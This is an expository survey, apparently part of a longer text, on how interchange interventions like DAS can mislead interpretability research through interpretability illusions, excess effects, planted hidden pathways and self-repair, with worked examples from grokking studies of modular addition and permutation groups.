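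The evidence for the residual-stream direction was much stronger. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for unrelated directions, and the heads known to produce the position signal write to it. Makelov and colleagues therefore still recommend DAS, but on the residual stream, where everything at a position has to pass. They also recommend checking how a direction works as well as whether it changes the answer.

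The illusion may also explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it. For example, adding a simple update to one MLP's weights can change where a model says the Eiffel Tower is. Makelov and colleagues show that such edits are nearly equivalent to intervening along one direction, so an edit can succeed by activating a dormant path.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, accept in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". Their main argument is that the test of dropping the ignored part also rejects the direction that Makelov and colleagues call genuine. In the three-unit network, that direction is (0, 0, 1). Its ignored part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), because 2·(−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Dropping that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With this shorter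 vector, the swap formula moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, while the full swap would give 5.

This calculation depends on not rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length makes the output 5 again. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but here it removes the discrepancy. The test still fails, because the responsive part of *every* direction in this network points along (0, 2, 1), so the illusory direction passes the rescaled test too. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the genuine one 20%, so the wrong one would score higher. Wu and colleagues' broader point therefore holds for the toy network, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the GPT-2 results, where the MLP and residual-stream directions behaved very differently under the same test.

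Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right. A large percentage reduction in the model's preference can also be trivial. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the swap lowers this to 0.5025, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three components with this much influence would together change the answer.

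The objection to a second experiment is stronger. To change a single fact, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of prompts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may encode only "give the source's answer". In the conference version, which Geiger co-authored, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) write that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because the name experiment used new names, objects and sentence templates for testing.

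Makelov and colleagues agree with Wu and colleagues about what the swap does to the network, but the two groups disagree about which descriptions of the network are legitimate. Makelov and colleagues concede that their toy example has no privileged coordinates. If we rotate its three hidden units so that v becomes an axis, v carries x to the output, and we can choose the other two axes so that one is disconnected and the other dormant. In GPT-2, a similar redescription would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues think is a bad way to describe a model whose heads and MLPs do different jobs. They also consider whether the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel, but think it unlikely that this would happen in every MLP between two communicating components. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of latent causal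 structure. Makelov and colleagues have the better case about which signal the network uses on ordinary inputs, since the MLP as a whole hardly affected the answer until someone intervened.

### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

In the GPT-2 table, swapping the learned residual-stream direction changed the answer more than swapping the entire residual stream that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz noticed that this is common in published results and asked whether the extra effect comes from the network or from the training objective.

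Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient of z, which gives how much z changes per small step in each direction. To first order (treating the later layers as linear over the range of the swap), the effects are

whole state: w·Δ

one direction d of length 1: (w·d)(d·Δ)

If we split the space into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to w·Δ. One direction's effect can therefore exceed this total only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

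Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this in two dimensions. The input changes only the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0), while the output depends equally on both, so w = (1, 1). Swapping along the first axis has an effect of 1, the same as swapping the whole state. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w has the largest effect, 1.207. If w is instead (0, 1), the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant, which reproduces the illusion.

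| Gradient w | What was swapped | Change to the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Best direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| (1, 1) | Remainder | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |
| (0, 1) | Whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | Best direction | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | Remainder | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |

The extra effect comes from moving the second coordinate, which the input never moves. The remainder has a negative effect only because it moves that coordinate back. So a larger effect is not evidence that the direction isolates the variable more cleanly.

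For a single pair, the largest effect one direction can have is ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|). If θ is the angle between w and Δ, this is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole state. For many pairs, the maximum average effect is the largest eigenvalue of the average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ), and the whole state's average effect is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for DAS, keeps falling as the probability of the desired answer rises, so training with it tends to select directions near the maximum.

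#### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. They began at the *readout*, the last activation before the model scores the next token, where swapping the whole state gives exactly T. When they trained DAS with cross-entropy, its effect exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, and the median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times T, depending on the model. When they trained from the same starting directions using squared error with T as the target, the effects differed from T by a median of 3.0%.

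The geometry accurately predicts the size of the excess. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the change in the state and the direction the answer depends on was 79.7°. At that angle, the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times T. The maximum calculated for each task before any training differed from the largest effect a search found by a median of 2.1–5.6%, depending on the model.

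Inside the network, researchers have to measure the effect of swapping the whole state at one position. At the word "cherished" in layer 10 of the film-review example, swapping the whole activation moved the answer by 0.09 T, while swapping along the DAS direction moved it by 0.86 T. Across six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places. When Tanyel and Ayvaz set the target of the squared error to the whole-state effect at each place, most of the excess disappeared.

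Much of the excess inside the network depends on attention, because a learned direction can make the last token attend to a position it would otherwise mostly ignore. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns fixed, the DAS effect at "cherished" fell by 89%. Across all places, this removed 58% of the excess but only 10% of the whole-state effect.

An excess can also be genuine. If p and q both equal x and the output is 2p − q, swapping p alone has twice the effect of swapping everything, and the network does use p. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked for such opposing signals in tasks on grammatical number, where the original pairs also changed the noun. The excess was about the same size with pairs that changed only the number. They acknowledge that this check cannot separate number from some other feature of plural words.

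#### Two published results

CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, ranks methods by how strongly their swaps change the output. DAS ranks first, with a median score two to three times that of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code exchanges the base and source token positions, which affects 19 of the tasks. After they corrected this, mean differences and probes scored close to whole-state patching on those tasks, while DAS still scored higher on all of them. Whole-state patching scored about the same at the places DAS favoured as at its own best places, so the choice of where to intervene does not explain the remaining gap. The ranking therefore partly measures which method's objective rewards the largest effect.

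The other result is from Tigges and colleagues (2024), whose one-dimensional sentiment direction scored 109.8% in Pythia-1.4b. Their code swaps the direction at every token position of a layer, where swapping the whole state scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code and got 114.7%, with a 95% band from 85.0% to 137.4%. Across seven models, the band included 100% in six and lay below it in one, so swapping this direction doesn't reliably score higher than swapping the whole state.

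#### The reporting check

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence, whichever is larger.
2. Report the ratio of the learned effect to this one. If it is reliably above 1, treat the excess as a product of the chosen direction, and not as stronger evidence about the place.
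3. If the whole state has no detectable positive effect but the learned direction does, do not conclude that the network uses that place.

They also recommend repeating the swap with attention held fixed. This check needs at most five patched runs per pair and would have immediately flagged the MLP direction in GPT-2 (46.7% against −8%).

But the check measures the size of an effect, and a wrong direction can have an effect of the right size. In the three-unit network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it passes. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated in several other ways has a ratio above 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz say that the check doesn't establish whether a direction is the variable's. Their experiments cover only swaps in base models, so the numbers may not carry over to steering or to chat models.

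### Activations that no input produces

Swapping part of an activation can create a combination that never occurs naturally, even though each piece comes from a real input. Grant and colleagues give a simple proof for a class whose activations fill a disc of radius r. With the disc's centre as the origin, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is √2·r from the centre and so outside the disc. They also found departures from natural activations in practice when they tested mean-difference vectors, sparse autoencoders and a version of DAS.

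Some departures are harmless. If a change v satisfies Wv = 0 for a later weight matrix W, then W(h + v) = Wh and the rest of the computation is unaffected. The same holds if later layers depend only on the sign of a number and the swap changes only its size. However, a departure that doesn't affect the final output can still matter for a claim about an intermediate layer if it alters that layer.

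Other departures switch on a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three hidden units that output zero unless their input is positive. It assigns an input to class A if any of them is active. On natural class-A inputs, only the first or the second unit is ever active, and on class-B inputs none is. Adding the mean difference between the classes to a class-B activation should turn it into class A, and it does. For one of the two kinds of class-B input, though, the answer changes only because the third unit becomes active, which never happens on a natural input of either class. Someone who looked only at the output would count this as a success and learn nothing about how the network normally recognizes class A. (Researchers have planted pathways like this on purpose, to test methods on networks whose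 mechanism they know.)

A hidden pathway can also cause errors that the original test misses. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, which depends partly on a separate context signal. The altered activation gives class A when this signal is below 0.75 and class C when it is above, whereas natural inputs give class C only when the signal is above 1.25. A researcher who tested only signals below 0.75 would miss the error.

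Grant and colleagues address this by training DAS with an extra penalty that pulls each swapped activation toward the average of natural activations with the same values of the variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. In synthetic tests, training on the penalty alone gave directions that transferred better to classes left out of training. They caution that staying closer to natural activations lowers the risk of a hidden pathway but does not eliminate it. Limiting the size of the change would not prevent the illusion either, because the swap along v is never longer than the natural difference between the two activations.

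### A learned subspace with controls

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, combine several tests that go beyond a successful swap. They gave models pairs of statements such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green", and tested whether a single internal signal determines which context the model takes the colour from. The contexts included paintings, beliefs, dreams, the past and hypothetical situations.

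They used DAS to learn a subspace in which swapping the model's internal state between two contexts makes it report the colour from the other context. In Qwen2.5-3B, an open-weight model with 36 layers, swapping along a learned direction succeeded on 88.3% of new examples, and swapping a four-dimensional subspace succeeded on 100%. A random direction and the mean difference each succeeded on 58.3%. Without the random control, the result for the mean difference might have looked like a finding. Because the four-dimensional subspace succeeded on every example, the success rate can't show whether it moved the output further than swapping the whole state would have.

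The next test is a *double dissociation*, in which each of two interventions changes its own target but not the other's. Steele and colleagues gave the model a rule that assigns blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. They trained one subspace to change the colour the model reports and another to change the person it names.

| Model | Subspace trained on | Colour changed (%) | Person changed (%) |
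|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Colour | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Person | 32 | 100 |
| Falcon3-3B | Colour | 100 | 49 |
| Falcon3-3B | Person | 29 | 100 |

In Qwen, swapping the colour subspace has a specific effect, which damage to the activation would not produce. The other three rows show some spillover, and each comes from a single training run. A third model, Pythia-2.8b, couldn't apply the rule, so its result can't be interpreted. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model uses different subspaces to report a colour and to reason with it. However, the subspaces might differ partly because the model is about to produce a colour in one test and a name in the other.

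In the last test, Steele and colleagues trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one type of context and applied it unchanged to the others. They scored transfer on a scale where 0 is the success rate of random subspaces and 1 is the rate on the original type, and decided in advance that 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism. The average scores were 0.73 for Qwen, 0.89 for Pythia and 0.71 for Falcon3, although some Falcon3 runs fell below the threshold. A subspace trained on the past also worked for the future in 81–90% of cases, compared with 27–33% for random subspaces. This answers Wu and colleagues' criticism of directions trained and tested on a single pair, because a direction that only fit its training examples should not work on a new type of context.

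Transfer is weaker evidence for a signal that selects the *context*. Every type of context used the same four colours, so a subspace that carries the colour about to be reported would also transfer, and comparison with a random subspace does not rule this out. This concern is greatest for Qwen, where Steele and colleagues intervened at layer 34, after the heads at layers 31–33 that they identify as writing the colour to the output. In Falcon3 they intervened at layer 13, well before the corresponding heads at layers 19–21, so Falcon3's score, though lower, is probably better evidence for a shared selector.

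## Tests on networks whose mechanism is known

When a swap between two inputs produces the predicted answer, the network may not have used its usual mechanism to produce it. Researchers can't check this in an ordinary language model because nobody knows what its usual mechanism is. They therefore test their methods on networks whose mechanism they know, either because they built it in or because the network is small enough to analyse completely.

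### Where known mechanisms come from

*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, so the programmer knows what every part computes. The paper acknowledges that anyone is unlikely to compile a full language model this way, and compiled weights need not resemble weights found by training. *InterpBench* (2024) reduces this difference with 85 "semi-synthetic" transformers, trained by gradient descent to respond to swaps of internal states as a compiled circuit would. It also includes a model with six layers and only 64 numbers per activation, which follows a simplified version of the circuit proposed to explain how GPT-2 completes sentences about Mary and John.

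Researchers can also add a known mechanism to a pretrained language model, or train a small network on arithmetic and work out everything it does.

### Planting a hidden pathway

In September 2026, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

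where x is the input to an MLP a few layers after the place of the intervention and u is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the largest value that u·x reaches on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all those prompts, and the model's behaviour doesn't change. An intervention that pushes x further than any prompt does will switch the unit on, and its output can then change the answer.

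The two tasks were choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, and choosing "he" or "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that". To label a successful intervention, the researchers repeated it with the planted units turned off. If the answer flipped, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

The pathways come in four families. The planted signal adds new units in the first, drives one existing neuron in the second, and drives 64 existing neurons in the third. In all three, it causes unusual activity in individual units. The fourth family spreads the signal over 128 existing neurons and clips it to keep each neuron within its natural range, so only the combination of their values is unnatural.

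Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions, including whole-state patches, mean differences and DAS. They asked which checks could distinguish interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism from genuine successes. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models on the pronoun task.

| Check | Three visible families | Clipped family |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural activations | 0.21–0.44 | 0.25–0.46 |
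| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–0.94 | 0.39–0.70 |
| Projecting onto nearby natural activations, then clamping | 0.82–0.93 | 0.48–0.85 |

The first row covers two measures, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted through the nearest thirty. Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes were *closer* to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activation can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. This may partly be because they set the pathways' thresholds just above the natural range, so a hidden pathway that arose in training might not show the same reversal. The result still shows that an activation can look natural and work through the wrong mechanism.

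### The clamping test

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the intervention. They record the range of each later MLP neuron over natural prompts that lead to a given answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then rerun the intervention with every later neuron held inside the range for the answer it produced. If LD is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, and s is its sign, the test measures

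HPC = max(0, s·(LD − LD_clamped)) / median natural |LD|

HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution. A value of 1 means that clamping removed as much preference as the model typically has on a natural prompt.

The high scores on the visible families are almost guaranteed. A new unit that is always silent has a natural range of zero, so clamping switches it off, which is nearly how the correct label is defined. Liu and Chen therefore call these families sanity checks and treat the clipped family as the informative one. On the clipped family, clamping alone did poorly on the pronoun task. Clamping worked better in both Pythia models when each layer's activation was first moved onto a surface fitted to nearby natural activations, but the score with this step was 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through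 attention.

### How often DAS takes the planted route

DAS readily used the visible pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models that contained them, the planted units supplied more than half of the margin in 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task. On verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen. For the clipped pathways, the share on the pronoun task was only 6–25%. Liu and Chen had made the planted pathways easy to use, and the optimizer seems to take whichever route is easier.

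They also barred DAS from the 32 directions of greatest variation and from the direction it had learned on the unmodified model. This restricted version still changed 8–26% of pronouns in models with visible pathways, and at least three quarters of these successes ran mainly through the planted units. In GPT-2, adding a penalty on unnatural later activity to ordinary DAS cut the share of successes that ran mainly through the planted units from at least 98.5% to under 5%, and lowered the success rate by 6 to 11 percentage points. With the same penalty, at least 92% of the restricted version's remaining successes on the pronoun task still ran mainly through those units.

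The problem looked rare in unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions had an HPC above 1 in any model or task. To check what this threshold misses, Liu and Chen applied it to the planted models. It flagged 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways and at most 2.6% of those through clipped ones. So standard interventions on these tasks probably don't rely on neurons working far outside their usual range, but they could rely on unusual combinations of activations. All the interventions were in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS, so the low rate doesn't contradict the illusion they found inside an MLP.

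Qwen was an exception. When only the largest direction of variation and the ordinary DAS direction were excluded, 49 of 154 restricted-DAS successes on verb agreement exceeded the threshold, all from interventions at the final token. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism here. In Pythia-6.9B, none of 2,232 comparable successes exceeded the threshold.

### Addition on a circle

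Researchers can plant a pathway in a network to test whether a method can show that a proposed mechanism is wrong. Establishing the actual mechanism takes much more work, and researchers have come closest to doing so in small networks that do arithmetic.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Such networks show *grokking*: they memorize the training examples quickly and only much later start to answer new ones correctly. Nanda and colleagues argue that the finished network works as follows:

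1. It places each number a on a circle, as cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k.
2. It combines the two inputs with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching one for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

On one circle, the correct answer scores 1, only slightly more than the next-best score of cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles with different values of k. The next-best answers differ from circle to circle, so the correct answer has a larger lead in the total.

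The evidence covers most of the conditions for an identity claim. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, account for nearly all of the map from MLP neurons to answers. The formula in step 3 explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with the formula improved the test loss. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, and removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly. There are only 12,769 possible inputs, so Nanda and colleagues could run these tests on all of them. They also found a sixth frequency in the embeddings, a signal that later parts of the network hardly use.

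### One algorithm or two

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that the circle does not determine what the network does with it. They call the procedure above the *Clock* and describe an alternative, the *Pizza*, in which the network first averages the two points on the circle. The average is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The average of the two inputs' points on the circle lies on a line through the centre that depends only on the sum, so the network can find the answer from that line without multiplying the inputs. But the average's distance from the centre depends on a − b. If the two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is at the centre and gives no information about the sum. The Pizza's scores therefore have an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|.

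Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers trained to add modulo 59, a standard one and one with attention held constant. Both used circular embeddings, so a probe for the circle would have succeeded on either. In the constant-attention model, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%, so a formula for the wrong algorithm can fit quite well. The models' gradients also differed. The Pizza algorithm, unlike the Clock, treats the two inputs symmetrically, and the average similarity between the gradients for the two inputs was 0.99 in the constant-attention model and 0.33 in the standard one.

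The constant-attention model's embeddings also contained accompanying circles that did little. The model reached 99.7% accuracy with three circles alone, but 16.7% with only the three that accompanied them. Zhong and colleagues guess that the accompanying circles helped early in training, before weight decay pruned the parts of the model that used them.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms. In the networks they studied, the input to a first-layer neuron is close to

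cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

with phases φ and φ′ that training sets. If the phases are equal, this expands to (cos wa + cos wb)cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb)sin φ, so the neuron depends only on the sum of the two points, as in the Pizza. Across hundreds of trained networks the phases were nearly always close to equal, with standard attention as well as constant. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' own Clock models and found the Pizza's disc in it, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variance in a group of neurons. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur in practice.

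This is good evidence that the two kinds of network start from the same arrangement of points. It's weaker evidence that they run the same algorithm, because for later layers the comparison mostly counts loops and holes in the set of activations, and different computations can produce the same counts. Whether Zhong and colleagues found two algorithms or two versions of one depends partly on which differences are enough to make two algorithms distinct, which is the same question that came up about coordinates.

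### The dispute over multiplying permutations

A similar dispute arose over a harder task. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another gives a third. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to predict the third from the first two. They proposed that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Mathematicians call such an assignment of matrices a *representation* of the group of rearrangements, which is a different sense of the word from the one used so far. The circle in modular addition is a special case.

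Chughtai and colleagues found that the embeddings occupied only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly those belonging to two of these representations. The scores predicted from those two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. Keeping only the predicted part of the scores lowered the test loss by 70%, and removing the relevant components destroyed performance.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and came to a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron's input took only a few distinct values. The 120 rearrangements fell into sets, called *cosets*, and all members of a set had the same effect on the neuron. In a typical case, the contributions from the two inputs cancel if and only if the combined rearrangement moves one particular object to one particular place. Twenty-five such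 facts, one for each object and place, identify the answer without matrix multiplication. The scores still correlate with Chughtai and colleagues' formula, because counting the cosets that two rearrangements share gives a similar number.

Most of the evidence for the matrix account therefore fits the coset account as well. Stander and colleagues also tested their coset account by intervening on 128 networks. Exchanging the embeddings of the two inputs cut accuracy to about 1%, and reversing the sign of one input's contribution cut it to zero. Reversing the signs of both contributions left it at 100%. Replacing the hidden layer's nonlinearity with an absolute value, which should make the cancellation easier to detect, lowered the loss. The first two results would hold for almost any mechanism that combines two inputs, but the last two are distinctive of the coset account.

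### Reconciling the two accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (not the group that replied to Makelov and colleagues) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) that both accounts described individual neurons correctly but did not fully explain how the neurons work together. The matrices only permute a small set of vectors that the network has learned. In the most common case, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors from the set. The permutations that leave a given vector in place form a subgroup, and the cosets come from this subgroup.

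They also ran Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew could not work by cosets, and the results went in the same direction. So passing those tests was weak evidence for the coset account.

As a stricter test, Wu and colleagues turned each explanation into a proof about accuracy. They built an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. By symmetry, one run of this network is enough to determine its accuracy on every input. They then calculated how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. The real network must be right wherever the correct answer's lead in the idealized network is larger than this difference. Checking every input directly takes about three times as long, so using the explanation makes the accuracy faster to verify.

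The new account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks. The coset account guaranteed nothing for any network, though Wu and colleagues caution that their translation of it may have been too pessimistic. The new account failed on about half of the networks, and inspection showed why for many of them. Some, for instance, lacked neurons for certain pairs. All of these networks had the neuron-level patterns that the earlier papers describe, so those patterns were not enough to identify the mechanism.

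### Predicting the subspace before training

*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually work out a grokked network's mechanism at the end of training and then trace it back through earlier checkpoints. In the December 2026 preprint *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang instead use the multiplication table to calculate where the embeddings should end up. For rearrangements of five objects, the theory allows two smallest candidate subspaces, each with 16 of the 120 dimensions. Without intervention, networks finished training with a median of 90.5% of their embedding (by squared length) in such a subspace, compared with about 13% at a random start. Confining a network to the subspace from the beginning cut the median time to generalize from 64,050 steps to 150.

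Jeong and colleagues also show that networks confined to certain other subspaces never exceed an accuracy calculated in advance, which can be as low as 1/60. This result is weaker evidence of what trained networks do than the 90.5%, which training was not forced to produce. The restriction removes information at the input, and the limit holds for any network.

The prediction does not specify which of the two candidates a network will learn. Wu and colleagues' account suggests that networks should favor the one that needs fewer neurons. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for one candidate and 100 for the other, and networks do learn the smaller circuit more often. The prediction also does not determine the algorithm, since the matrix, coset and vector-set accounts are all compatible with the same subspace. Similarly, researchers studying addition agreed early on about the circle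 but disagreed for years about what the network does with it.

### Why full analysis does not scale directly

Stander and colleagues note that they had a small network, access to every possible input, a mathematical basis suited to the task, and a task that mathematicians already understood. Researchers studying a language model have none of these advantages. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion two-token prompts, so nobody can test an explanation on every input the model might receive. There is also no multiplication table from which to calculate which subspace should represent "this request is harmful".

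Another difficulty with proofs is that the part of a network an explanation leaves out looks like noise, and a proof has to assume the worst case for its effect. These worst cases compound as the computation proceeds. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which introduced the approach that Wu and colleagues use, identifies this as a main obstacle even for one-layer transformers with no MLP that pick the largest of a few numbers.

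## How later layers compensate for a removed signal

Researchers often test a component by deleting it and checking whether the output changes. This test can miss a signal that the network uses, because another part of the network may make up for the loss.

Suppose two hidden units, a and b, both hold x, which is 0 or 1, and the output is max(a, b). Setting either unit to zero leaves the output equal to x, but setting both to zero makes the output 0 for every input. Someone who deleted the units one at a time would conclude that neither is needed, although together they carry all the information about x that reaches the output.

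Deleting b also had no effect in the earlier network with a spare copy, but there the output never used b. The table compares these two networks with a third, in which b gets its value from a.

| How the network works | a deleted | b deleted | Both deleted | b set to 1 when x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output reads only a | 0 | x | 0 | 0 |
| Output is max(a, b), each computed from x | x | x | 0 | 1 |
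| Output is max(a, b), with b copied from a | 0 | x | 0 | 1 |

Copying b's value from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = 0 changes the output only if the output depends on b. The opposite swap is the same as deleting b, and it doesn't change the output in any of the three networks. Researchers who swap activations should therefore do it in both directions.

### Backup, cancellation and rescaling

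A component can raise the answer's score itself, which is its *direct effect*, and it can also write something that later components use. Deleting it and letting the later layers run again measures its *total effect*, which includes both. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as

self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

If an attention head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, and deleting it lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

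At least three mechanisms can produce such a gap. One is backup, in which a later component supplies the missing contribution from another source.

Self-repair can also result from cancellation. Suppose an early component adds x to a score, and a later component reads this and adds −0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Deleting the early component removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3x. The formula then gives 0.7x of self-repair, although no other component has taken over the early one's function.

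The third is rescaling. Before the unembedding matrix, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Deleting a component often shortens the residual stream, so S falls to S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1)·(original score) + (S/S′)·(change in direct effect)

Suppose the correct token's score was 10, the deleted head had contributed 0.5 of that, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling alone makes up for 0.19 of the missing 0.5.

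Only backup is evidence that the network had the information somewhere else, because in pure cancellation the later component gets all its information from the early one.

### Early measurements

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because deleting a layer should also disrupt the later layers that depend on it.

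"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" gives examples in which deleting one attention layer made a later one contribute more. The effect is named after the mythical monster that regrows its heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top token, also lowered it less. When the deleted layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The effect appeared even though DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that researchers had suspected was the source of such robustness.

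The compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in how later contributions changed. But the MLPs produced almost all of the response to deleting that layer, so the clearest case of the Hydra effect was mostly cancellation.

Rushing and Nanda deleted single heads instead of whole layers, and used general text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. For some tokens, the score rose when they deleted a head that had been increasing it. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

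They estimated that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This estimate is rough because they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, which hides the cases where rescaling made the loss worse. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They also traced cancellation to small sets of neurons. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons differed between prompts. In one small model, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of tokens.

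### Deleting the main circuit first

The best-documented backups appear when GPT-2 Small completes sentences about Mary and John. Three heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. Deleting all three lowers the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight other heads, which earlier research labeled backups, rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Deleting the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

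Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, present a way to find such backups without knowing them in advance. The researcher supplies a set S of main components, here the name movers, and then:

1. deletes a candidate head u from the intact model and records how much the output changes;
2. deletes S and takes the damaged model as a new baseline;
3. deletes u from the damaged model as well and records the change from that baseline;
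4. ranks the candidates by how much the second change exceeds the first.

In symbols, where z is the model's list of token scores after the deletion in the subscript,

growth(u) = E(z_S − z_S∪u) − E(z₀ − z_u)

Here z₀ comes from the intact model, and E measures the size of a change, giving more weight to tokens that the intact model rated as likely. The method doesn't require the right answer. In the max(a, b) network with x = 1, deleting b changes the output by 0 if a is present and by 1 if a has already been deleted. In the network that reads only a, both changes are 0, so the comparison distinguishes a backup from an unused copy.

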